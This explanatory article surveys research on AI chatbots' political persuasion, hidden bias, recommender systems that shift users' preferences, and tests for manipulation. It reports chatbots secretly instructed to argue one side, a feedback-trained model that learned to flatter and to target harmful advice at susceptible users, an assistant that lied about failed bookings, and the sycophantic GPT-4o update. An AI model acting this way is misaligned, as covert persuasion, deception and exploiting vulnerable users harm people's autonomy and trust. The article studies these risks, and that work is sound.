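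Many of those claims were wrong. Across the study, 81% were accurate, but the share for the newer version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions stressed facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That works out to about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 0.9 for the average chatbot.

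The inaccurate claims do not seem to be what persuades people, though. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors are probably a by-product of making so many claims.

The other study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, tested opinions of candidates, which proved harder to change. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, an average that includes people who already supported that candidate. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and voters in Canada and Poland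 who backed the opposing candidate moved by up to ten, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Voters had presumably heard far more about Trump than about the measure, so a chatbot had less to add about him. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents.

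### How long the effect lasts

A month later, about a third of the effect remained in the American study and 36% to 42% in the British one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed participants for longer and compared several models with human persuaders arguing for the same positions. The humans included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. Immediately after the conversations, the models had moved opinions by 12.9 points and the humans by 7.3. Five to ten months later, 1.9 points of the models' effect remained, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

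The models' advantage over people seems to come from writing more and faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

### Biases that users don't know about

A company that wanted to influence its users might prefer a slant they would not recognise. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them that the versions differed. In one task, participants rated their opinions on little-known topics on a seven-point scale before and after asking the model about them. On two topics that liberals tend to favour, apartment buildings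 in residential areas and a wildlife law called the Lacey Act, Democrats who used the conservative version moved further right than those who used the neutral one.

A regression on the odds of a shift gave a coefficient of 1.44 for the difference. This means the odds that a Democrat's opinion moved right by more than a given amount were about four times as high with the conservative version (e¹·⁴⁴ ≈ 4.2). The result for Republicans was almost the same.

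In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. After talking with the conservative version, Democrats cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques, but the conservative one emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised vulnerable residents and a fairer society.

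These were short, paid sessions on tasks the researchers had chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested a hidden bias over a longer period. Its participants, 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly set one group's chatbot to argue against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot for the next eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. A third group had no persuasion.

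| | Hidden persuasion, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift in support is too small to distinguish from zero. The hidden effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings.

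The secret instructions raised the share of users who saw the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the researchers divided the average effect by 0.51 to estimate the effect on people who did see it. This gives 0.034/0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a sustained argument, and the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled 54 words in a typical hidden attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

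### Does noticing the bias help?

About 54% of the participants who talked with a biased model in Fisher's study said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Their views shifted about as much as those of participants who did not notice the bias. People who said they knew more than average about AI were less affected in one comparison, among Democrats discussing conservative topics, but the evidence of protection was weak elsewhere. The groups compared were small and not randomly assigned, so the study could easily have missed a moderate protective effect.

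Users in the eight-week experiment rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them than the control group did, and 0.12 points higher for bias on the same kind of scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, so the damage to a company's business might take a while to appear.

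A warning in advance seems to protect people from AI persuasion better than noticing a bias on their own does. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers and others can prompt models to persuade, and that models may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced how much participants' opinions changed during the conversation by 48%, and it did not significantly lower their trust in AI generally. Adding which side the model would take to the warning made no detectable difference.

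The warning was randomly assigned, so this is stronger evidence than Fisher's comparisons. The results may differ because of timing. Readers warned in advance can question each claim as they read it, while those who recognise a slant only at the end have already absorbed much of it.

### Assistants with no political instructions

An AI assistant can influence users' political views even when its developer leaves politics out of its instructions. Researchers at Yale and Rutgers tested this with 1,912 Americans (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*). Participants read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote an ordinary version, a liberal one and a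 conservative one, all factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

Compared with Wikipedia, the ordinary summary moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal one. A difference of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving a single step while everyone else stayed put. The overall result is not very firm, because the ordinary summary had no significant effect in any of the three groups when the researchers looked separately at liberal, moderate and conservative readers. It also shows only that GPT-4o's and Wikipedia's accounts had different effects, not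 which was fairer. The participants read finished summaries and did not talk with a chatbot, although Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes the finding as chatbots influencing opinions without trying.

A second hint comes from actual conversations with Fisher's neutral version. On apartment buildings and the Lacey Act, it moved both Democrats and Republicans so far to the left that the liberal version had no further effect. The model may be slanted, or people may have learned what an unfamiliar law does and decided they like it. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to compare the model with a trusted neutral source, and on many political topics people would disagree about what that source should be.

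The 2026 midterm elections produced better evidence about how often people ask chatbots about politics than about how the answers affect them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* cites an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A larger share, 5.75%, concerned politics, public policy or social issues. McQue reported concerns that chatbots could influence voters' decisions by getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. But tests of chatbots record only the chatbots' answers. To find out whether a chatbot changed any votes, a researcher would need to compare similar voters with and without it.

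### From a few points to a vote

An average shift of three points on a 100-point scale can mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way. A voter's choice changes only if they cross the midpoint. For example, on a scale where 0 means certain to vote for Trump and 100 means certain to vote for Harris, 1,000 voters might be split into 480 at 5, 480 at 95 and 40 at 48. If a chatbot moved everyone three points towards Harris, only the 40 voters at 48 would change their choice, because they would cross to 51. If those 40 had started at 40 instead, the same shift would change nobody's choice.

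In Lin's study, about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles reported a different voting intention after the conversation, according to David Rand, one of its senior authors, in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. These intentions may not become votes. People report them minutes after hearing one side, perhaps partly to please the researchers, and may later hear the other side, forget the argument or not vote.

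Talking with a chatbot can change what people do immediately afterwards. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, while professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence. But when participants made a new decision about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect. A vote is more like the later decision, unless the conversation takes place just before the election.

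### Whether small effects matter

A sceptic can accept all these results and still expect little change in politics. Most of the large effects come from paid study participants. Voluntary users can stop at any time, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many will sustain long, demanding political discussions outside a survey. During an election, people also hear competing messages from campaigns, friends and newspapers. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, even though campaigns have strong incentives to make effective adverts.

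One reply is that a small effect can add up across many users. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman, a researcher who studied biased writing suggestions, points out that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The earlier figures allow a rough check. About 8% of American adults used chatbots for information about the midterms. Suppose all of them had met a chatbot that argued for the same candidate as hard as the one in Lin's study, that one in 25 had changed their intention, and that a third of those changes had lasted until the vote:

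0.08 × 0.04 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.1% of voters

In a state with seven million voters, that is about 7,500 people. Since each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, the margin would change by about 15,000. This would matter only in a very close race. The calculation also assumes a chatbot that campaigns openly with every user, which journalists would notice within hours. A hidden bias of the kind tested over eight weeks would switch far fewer votes. The effect would grow if more people asked chatbots about elections.

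Repetition and trust could also make everyday assistants more persuasive than an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey, but the evidence for this is weak so far. In the eight-week experiment, weekly surveys showed no build-up of the hidden effect. The third of users who gave the chatbot the most natural openings for persuasion averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third who gave the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Users who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved somewhat more than those who did not (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

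But eight weeks and one or two remarks are a poor test of how years of daily use might affect users' views. Viewers of a television channel hear the same slant night after night, and Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. The secret instructions were also deliberately mild. A developer could train a model to persuade instead of just prompting it, and could favour one side across many subjects, although outside testers could detect a broader slant more easily.

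Market concentration seems a more serious concern than the persuasiveness of any single answer. Rival campaigns' adverts partly cancel out, but a slant in one widely used assistant exposes all its users to the same bias. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that even if everyone had equal access to the most persuasive models, suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Competition between suppliers helps only if their products lean in different directions, but all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested gave answers closer to Democrats' views when given no information about the user.

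### Argument or manipulation?

If manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, we can learn little from the size of a shift about whether anyone was manipulated. Lin's participants knew that the model was meant to change their minds, and it gave them reasons they could question. When those reasons were true, this was ordinary persuasion, and it may have left some people better informed. Vargiu and Nai find it encouraging that politeness and evidence worked so well.

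Inaccurate claims weaken that defence, because users seem unable to filter them out. In the contest with human experts, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). An operator who knows this and still chooses the most persuasive settings is exploiting users' trust, even without telling the model to lie. Rand, quoted by AIhub, warns that arguments built on accurate claims can also "mislead by omission".

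The secret instructions about basic income were designed to manipulate users, though their effect was small. Each remark might have been a fair argument in an open debate, but users who wanted help with their household budget had no reason to expect one side of a debate. Fisher's biased versions similarly gave advocacy to participants who asked for information or budgeting help. "Manipulation" seems the wrong word for GPT-4o's history summaries, because nobody designed them to change opinions, but readers were no better able to correct for their emphasis.

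Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A user who knows that a chatbot is arguing for Harris can look up the case for Trump, but one who has asked for a plain summary may not realise there is another side to look for.

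## Can a system learn to change the preferences it is meant to serve?

In most of these persuasion experiments, a person told the assistant to persuade. A system could also learn to change people's views without being told to, if its training rewards the results. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system meant to serve those wants. Simulated systems learn to cause such shifts fairly easily. Training real systems on user approval has produced flattery, and a social media feed has changed political opinions, but neither case shows that a system learned to change people because its training rewarded the change.

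### How a reward can favour changing the user

The mechanism is easiest to see in a recommender system, a program that chooses which articles, posts or videos to show each user. The content it shows slightly changes what the user likes, and the system then receives a score based on the user's reaction, such as a click. Because the score reflects the user's tastes after the change, it includes no penalty for changing them.

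Take an invented news app. Balanced coverage earns 5 points a day from a certain user. One-sided coverage earns only 3 on the first day, because she finds it unfair, but reading it changes her taste, and from the second day it earns 8. Over ten days the totals are

balanced: 10 × 5 = 50
one-sided: 3 + 9 × 8 = 75

If the developer trains the app to maximise each day's score, it compares 5 with 3 and picks balanced coverage. If the developer trains it to maximise the ten-day total, it picks one-sided coverage. But by the user's original preferences, one-sided coverage is worth only 3 a day, or 30 over the ten days.

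A system that plans just two days ahead will choose one-sided coverage, because the total score is higher (3 + 8 = 11 against 10). If the user disliked the coverage more at first, so that the first day scored −100, it would still give a higher total for any system that planned at least 37 days ahead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this for users who can change once and cannot change back. If the average long-run score after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always score higher by changing the user.

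Short-sighted systems cause different problems. Suppose a misleading headline scores 7 points today instead of the usual 5, but damages the user's trust in the app so much that everything shown afterwards scores 2 a day. A system that plans for one day picks the headline, while one that plans for ten days avoids it, because the total would be 7 + 9 × 2 = 25 points instead of 50. Avoiding this kind of clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning. No single planning length removes every incentive to influence users, because some kinds of influence raise the score quickly and others slowly.

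### Which of a person's preferences should count?

Developers usually treat a user's preferences as fixed, so they never have to say which version of the user the system serves. Carroll and colleagues make that choice explicit. Write *θ*₀ for the user's state of mind on the first day, *θ*₁ for the next day and so on, and *R*(*θ*, *a*) for how much someone in state *θ* values content *a*. A system that collects clicks maximises

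*R*(*θ*₀, *a*₀) + *R*(*θ*₁, *a*₁) + *R*(*θ*₂, *a*₂) + …

whereas a system that served the original user would maximise

*R*(*θ*₀, *a*₀) + *R*(*θ*₀, *a*₁) + *R*(*θ*₀, *a*₂) + …

The two differ only in whether *θ* changes from day to day. In the example, suppose the changed user values balanced coverage at 4 a day.

| Whose preferences count | Balanced | One-sided | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
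| The user's on each day | 50 | 75 | One-sided |
| The original user's throughout | 50 | 30 | Balanced |
| The changed user's throughout | 40 | 80 | One-sided |
| Those the user ends up with | 50 | 80 | One-sided |

A system that serves only a user's original preferences would ignore any later change of mind, including one she reached by careful thought. If she had started out preferring one-sided news, the system would keep supplying it, and might even steer her back if she began to tire of it. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. An assistant that served only his original preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him at it while he was miserable.

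Judging everything by the preferences the user ends up with has the opposite fault, because any successful manipulation then counts as good. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with the usual way of training language models on human ratings. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so they may rate it highly because it flattered them or hid information from them.

A stricter rule would allow only influence that every version of the user prefers to having no system. One-sided coverage breaks this rule if the user would otherwise have read balanced news, because the original user gets 30 instead of 50. In many situations, though, the system can follow the rule only by doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each either permitted bad influence in some cases or made the system too cautious to be useful.

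The scores alone are not enough to settle the matter. If the one-sided coverage were replaced with long reports on public finance that bored the user on the first day and fascinated her by the second, every number would stay the same, but most people would call this education. Telling the two cases apart requires judging how the change came about, for instance whether the user had reasons she could examine. An AI delegate faces the same problem if its user's wishes have shifted over months of conversation with it, because following her current wishes may mean following its own earlier influence.

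### Simulated users who change

Researchers had noticed the incentive several years earlier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable. They also showed that an incentive developers believe they have excluded can return.

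The researchers tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains the program half a point in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. A program trained only to maximise its score in the current round should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers then trained many such programs side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs learned to cooperate, as if they were planning ahead, because the selection favoured programs whose earlier moves happened to set up good scores later.

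In a simulated news service, the same selection produced more accurate predictions but also larger changes in users' interests. The programs were then rotated among separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation. Companies also compare versions of a product and keep the one that performs best. This could reward long-term effects on users in a similar way, even if each version is optimized only for the next click.

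In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied the problem using political news. Their recommender showed each of five simulated users 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the other two kinds. The researchers assumed that each article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. They based this on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can polarise people.

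The recommender learned a three-step strategy. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users and left the centrist alone. The arithmetic is similar to the news app's. If seven right-wing articles were enough to bring the strong left user to the 75% limit, showing them would lose 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 expected clicks and gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 in the second half.

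But a simple program earned a similar number of clicks by recommending at random for a third of the session, then sticking with whichever source had done best. Deliberately polarising users was therefore hardly necessary, even where it worked, yet training repeatedly produced that strategy.

### Estimating a shift and penalising it

If a developer could predict such shifts before releasing a system, it could train the system to avoid them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do this. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to infer users' preferences and simulate how these would develop under a new recommender. They compare the simulated preferences with users' initial preferences and with the preferences users would develop if shown randomly chosen content, which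 stand in for natural change.

The new recommender is trained on the sum of three scores, which rate its content by the user's current preferences, by the initial ones and by the "natural" ones. In the news app example, if random content would have left the user unchanged, the sums are

balanced: 50 + 50 + 50 = 150
one-sided: 75 + 30 + 30 = 135

and a system that plans ten days ahead now picks balance.

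Simulated users produced the same reversal. The table shows average totals for recommenders that planned ahead.

| Content rated by | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without a penalty scored well by the preferences users had after it changed them, but slightly below zero by their original preferences. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement (the first row) by 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising revenue might disagree.

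Those figures also depend on the developer knowing exactly how users' preferences change. When the researchers trained and judged the recommenders with their estimated model of those changes instead, the penalised recommender still ranked higher. But the model gave the unpenalised one a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so it greatly understated the harm. The penalty also applies to good shifts as well as bad ones, so it would discourage the reports on public finance as much as the one-sided news.

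All three experiments used simulated users who changed according to rules the researchers wrote. The experiments show that common training methods can find and exploit such rules, but they don't show how closely real people follow them.

### Language models trained on approval

AI assistants learn from a different signal, users' ratings of their answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from users simulated by other language models. Over several rounds, the model talked with these users, received the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and was trained further on the results.

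In the political conversations, the model inferred the user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was. It was fairly sycophantic from the start and became more so. The model flattered users rather than changing their preferences, since it was rewarded for agreeing with opinions they already held.

Another setting came closer to the ten-day example. Users asked whether they should do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers concede that this setup is unrealistic, because they decided in advance that the harmful choice would please the user. But it shows that a model can learn to influence a user's decision to get a later reward, even when conversations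 last only two exchanges.

In the best-known result, users asked a model for personal advice, as they might ask a therapist, and 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while behaving well with almost everyone else. The other 98% rewarded sound advice, so giving it to everyone would have received 98 approvals per 100 users, while treating the two groups differently could receive all 100. The model told the groups apart using details in users' backgrounds. The training data often described the susceptible users as gullible, but the result held without such descriptions.

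Attempts to prevent this had mixed success. Adding examples of safe behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harm in the advice conversations, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. But in one setting, where the assistant had learned to lie about failed ticket bookings, after filtering it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The harmful behaviour also appeared in larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

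Williams and colleagues did not test whether a model would single out susceptible users in political conversations. A model would have a similar incentive to do so if some users rewarded agreement and others rewarded correction. When they tried longer conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the harm did not grow much, so their results provide little evidence about slow changes in people's views.

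### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had been trained partly with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

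OpenAI's checks had failed to stop the release. A small group of trial users liked the model and it did well in automated tests, but none of the automated tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

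This is the best evidence that the mechanism in Williams's simulations can affect a widely used assistant. It is weaker evidence that an assistant can change users' preferences, because OpenAI does not report that the update changed anyone's lasting preferences. OpenAI also does not discuss politics, and it calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

Rewarding long-term satisfaction may not stop a system from changing its users' preferences. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help against flattery that users later regret, much as longer planning helps against clickbait. But the user of the news app was more satisfied over ten days because her preferences had changed. A long-term measure would count that as a success unless the company also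 checked what she had wanted at the start.

### What social media feeds do to political attitudes

Social media companies have used engagement to choose content for far longer than AI companies have used it to train assistants, so feeds offer more evidence from real people. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. It compared the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed, and asked users about both sets.

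The posts the ranking chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Yet users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site so, judging by their behaviour, users seemed to favour a feed that they did not favour when asked.

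Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but may also have shown users more posts they agreed with. The study measured reactions to individual posts, so it cannot show whether the ranking had any effect on users' views that lasted beyond the survey.

Piccardi and colleagues tested a longer exposure in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X (formerly Twitter) for a week. It moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up for some people and down for others, which changed participants' hostility towards the opposing party. Because the researchers chose which posts to move, the result shows that a feed's order can affect people's feelings, but not that X's own ranking was designed to do so.

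Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election seem to be evidence against the idea that feed algorithms change users' political attitudes. Academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with posts in chronological order. These users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

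Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid 4,965 American X users to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some had to switch the algorithm off, as in the Meta study, and others had to switch it on. The table covers the 1,206 people who used the chronological feed before the experiment.

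| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities.

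Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers found that the algorithmic feed promoted conservative posts and led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following those activists after the algorithm was switched off, so their chronological feeds still showed the activists' posts. If the algorithm's effect also persisted on Facebook and Instagram, that could explain why the 2020 studies found no change.

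That explanation is plausible but not certain. The 24% who had been using the chronological feed had avoided the default setting, and they may respond differently from everyone else. The two companies' algorithms may also differ. Still, the Meta results are weaker evidence that feeds don't change attitudes than they first appeared, because the experiments tested only the effect of removing the algorithm.

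### How far real systems show the predicted effect

In the X experiment, the algorithm raised engagement and shifted opinions in the same seven weeks, which matches two parts of the predicted pattern. The experiment does not show that the algorithm shifted opinions in order to raise engagement. Under the strict standard Kasirzadeh and Evans propose for that claim, a system exploits its influence over users only if it would have learned to make different recommendations if recommendations could not change users.

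X's feed might well fail to meet that standard. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter ranked posts in April 2023 by predicting how a user would react to each one, such as whether they would reply or linger for two minutes. Such a system could promote conservative posts because they attract reactions, whether or not they changed anyone's opinions. The shift to the right would then be a side effect. It would matter just as much to the people whose views changed, but a company could reduce it by changing which posts it promotes, without having to remove a learned strategy.

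Systems that plan further ahead are more worrying. Carroll and colleagues noted in their work on penalties that training recommenders on long-term engagement was a growing trend by 2022, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurred in practice. The X experiment measures influence but does not identify its cause. To find the cause, researchers would need to retrain the company's system with the effect on users removed, which outsiders cannot do.

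There is currently stronger evidence that AI assistants might flatter users' political views than that they might change them. Agreeing with a user's politics wins an assistant immediate approval, whereas changing the user's views takes time and may annoy the user first. A chatbot instructed to persuade users about basic income barely moved their opinions after eight weeks of hidden arguments. Training that had to find this strategy by trial and error would therefore have little to reward.

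Assistants could become more likely to learn to change users' preferences if developers train them on results measured over months, such as subscription renewals, and if they remember enough about each person to learn what works. Training would then pick up small effects more easily, especially across millions of users. To detect such changes, a developer would have to record users' views before they start using the assistant, because later satisfaction scores come from people whose views it may already have changed.

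## How can hidden bias and manipulation be detected?

Records of users' views from before they started using an assistant would show whether those views had changed, but not whether the assistant had treated users fairly. Users can rarely judge its fairness from their own conversations. If someone asks about a sales tax to pay for buses and gets four drawbacks and two benefits, they can't see whether a user with different politics got the same list, or whether asking again would have produced four benefits and two drawbacks.

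Checking each sentence for accuracy may not reveal bias or manipulation, because a misleading answer can be entirely true. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who tells another person about recent plane crashes to stop them from boarding a plane. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many answers or many people.

### Four criteria for manipulation

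Carroll and colleagues break manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. For example, the assistant in the first section knows that a user feels guilty about an elderly parent, and remarks that people who vote against the bus tax are abandoning the old.

An assistant has an incentive to try to change a user's mind if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a diagram of the training process, with arrows from causes to effects. The incentive exists if a path runs from the assistant's reply through the user's opinion to the reward, but training may never lead the system to act on it. A language model can also learn to use guilt trips by imitating novels and online arguments, even if it is never rewarded for changing anyone's mind.

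Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if observers can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One possible test is to retrain an assistant that makes users feel guilty in a setting where guilt no longer works on them. If it switches to flattery, the guilt trip was probably a means to an end. Testers would need a great deal of access to run this experiment, and there is no agreed threshold for how much planning counts as intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking at the designers' intentions instead, or asking whether they could have foreseen the harm, as courts do in negligence cases.

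Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Testers can ask users whether they are aware of it, but users may be wrong, and the question may encourage them to say yes. Few people understand how a language model produces its answers, so almost all its influence is covert in a loose sense. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence people notice is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips can manipulate people without being hidden.

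To measure harm, testers would have to compare how the user fares with how they would have fared without the remark. Nobody can observe the second outcome, and when the outcome is a vote, people disagree about which is better. Counting every change as harm would penalise an assistant for correcting a false belief. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. If a user said in advance that they wanted to hear both sides, testers could judge the assistant by that preference instead of their own politics.

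No existing test measures all four criteria at once. Researchers instead test for slanted answers, count particular techniques or measure changes in people's opinions.

### Mirrored requests from opposing sides

In an even-handedness test, a model might be given mirrored requests for persuasive essays, one in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and one in favour of the Republicans'. The model fails if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, even if every sentence is accurate.

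Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

| Model | Even-handedness | Standing instructions used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
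| Grok 4 | 96% | Its developer's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its developer's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its developer's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its developer's |

The last column matters because Claude was instructed to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results. Part of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may therefore come from the instructions rather than the model. The score also doesn't show which party a model favours. If a model treats 5% of the pairs unequally, those roughly 68 pairs could all favour one party or split evenly between the two.

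Anthropic also counted how often the models acknowledged opposing views. Among the four models that did so most often, the rate ranged from 31% for Llama 4 to 46% for Claude Opus 4.1. A model that argues equally hard for whichever side the user requests can score well on even-handedness but poorly on this measure.

Two AI graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, gave the same verdict on even-handedness for 92% of pairs of answers, while human graders agreed on 85% in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they share a blind spot. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

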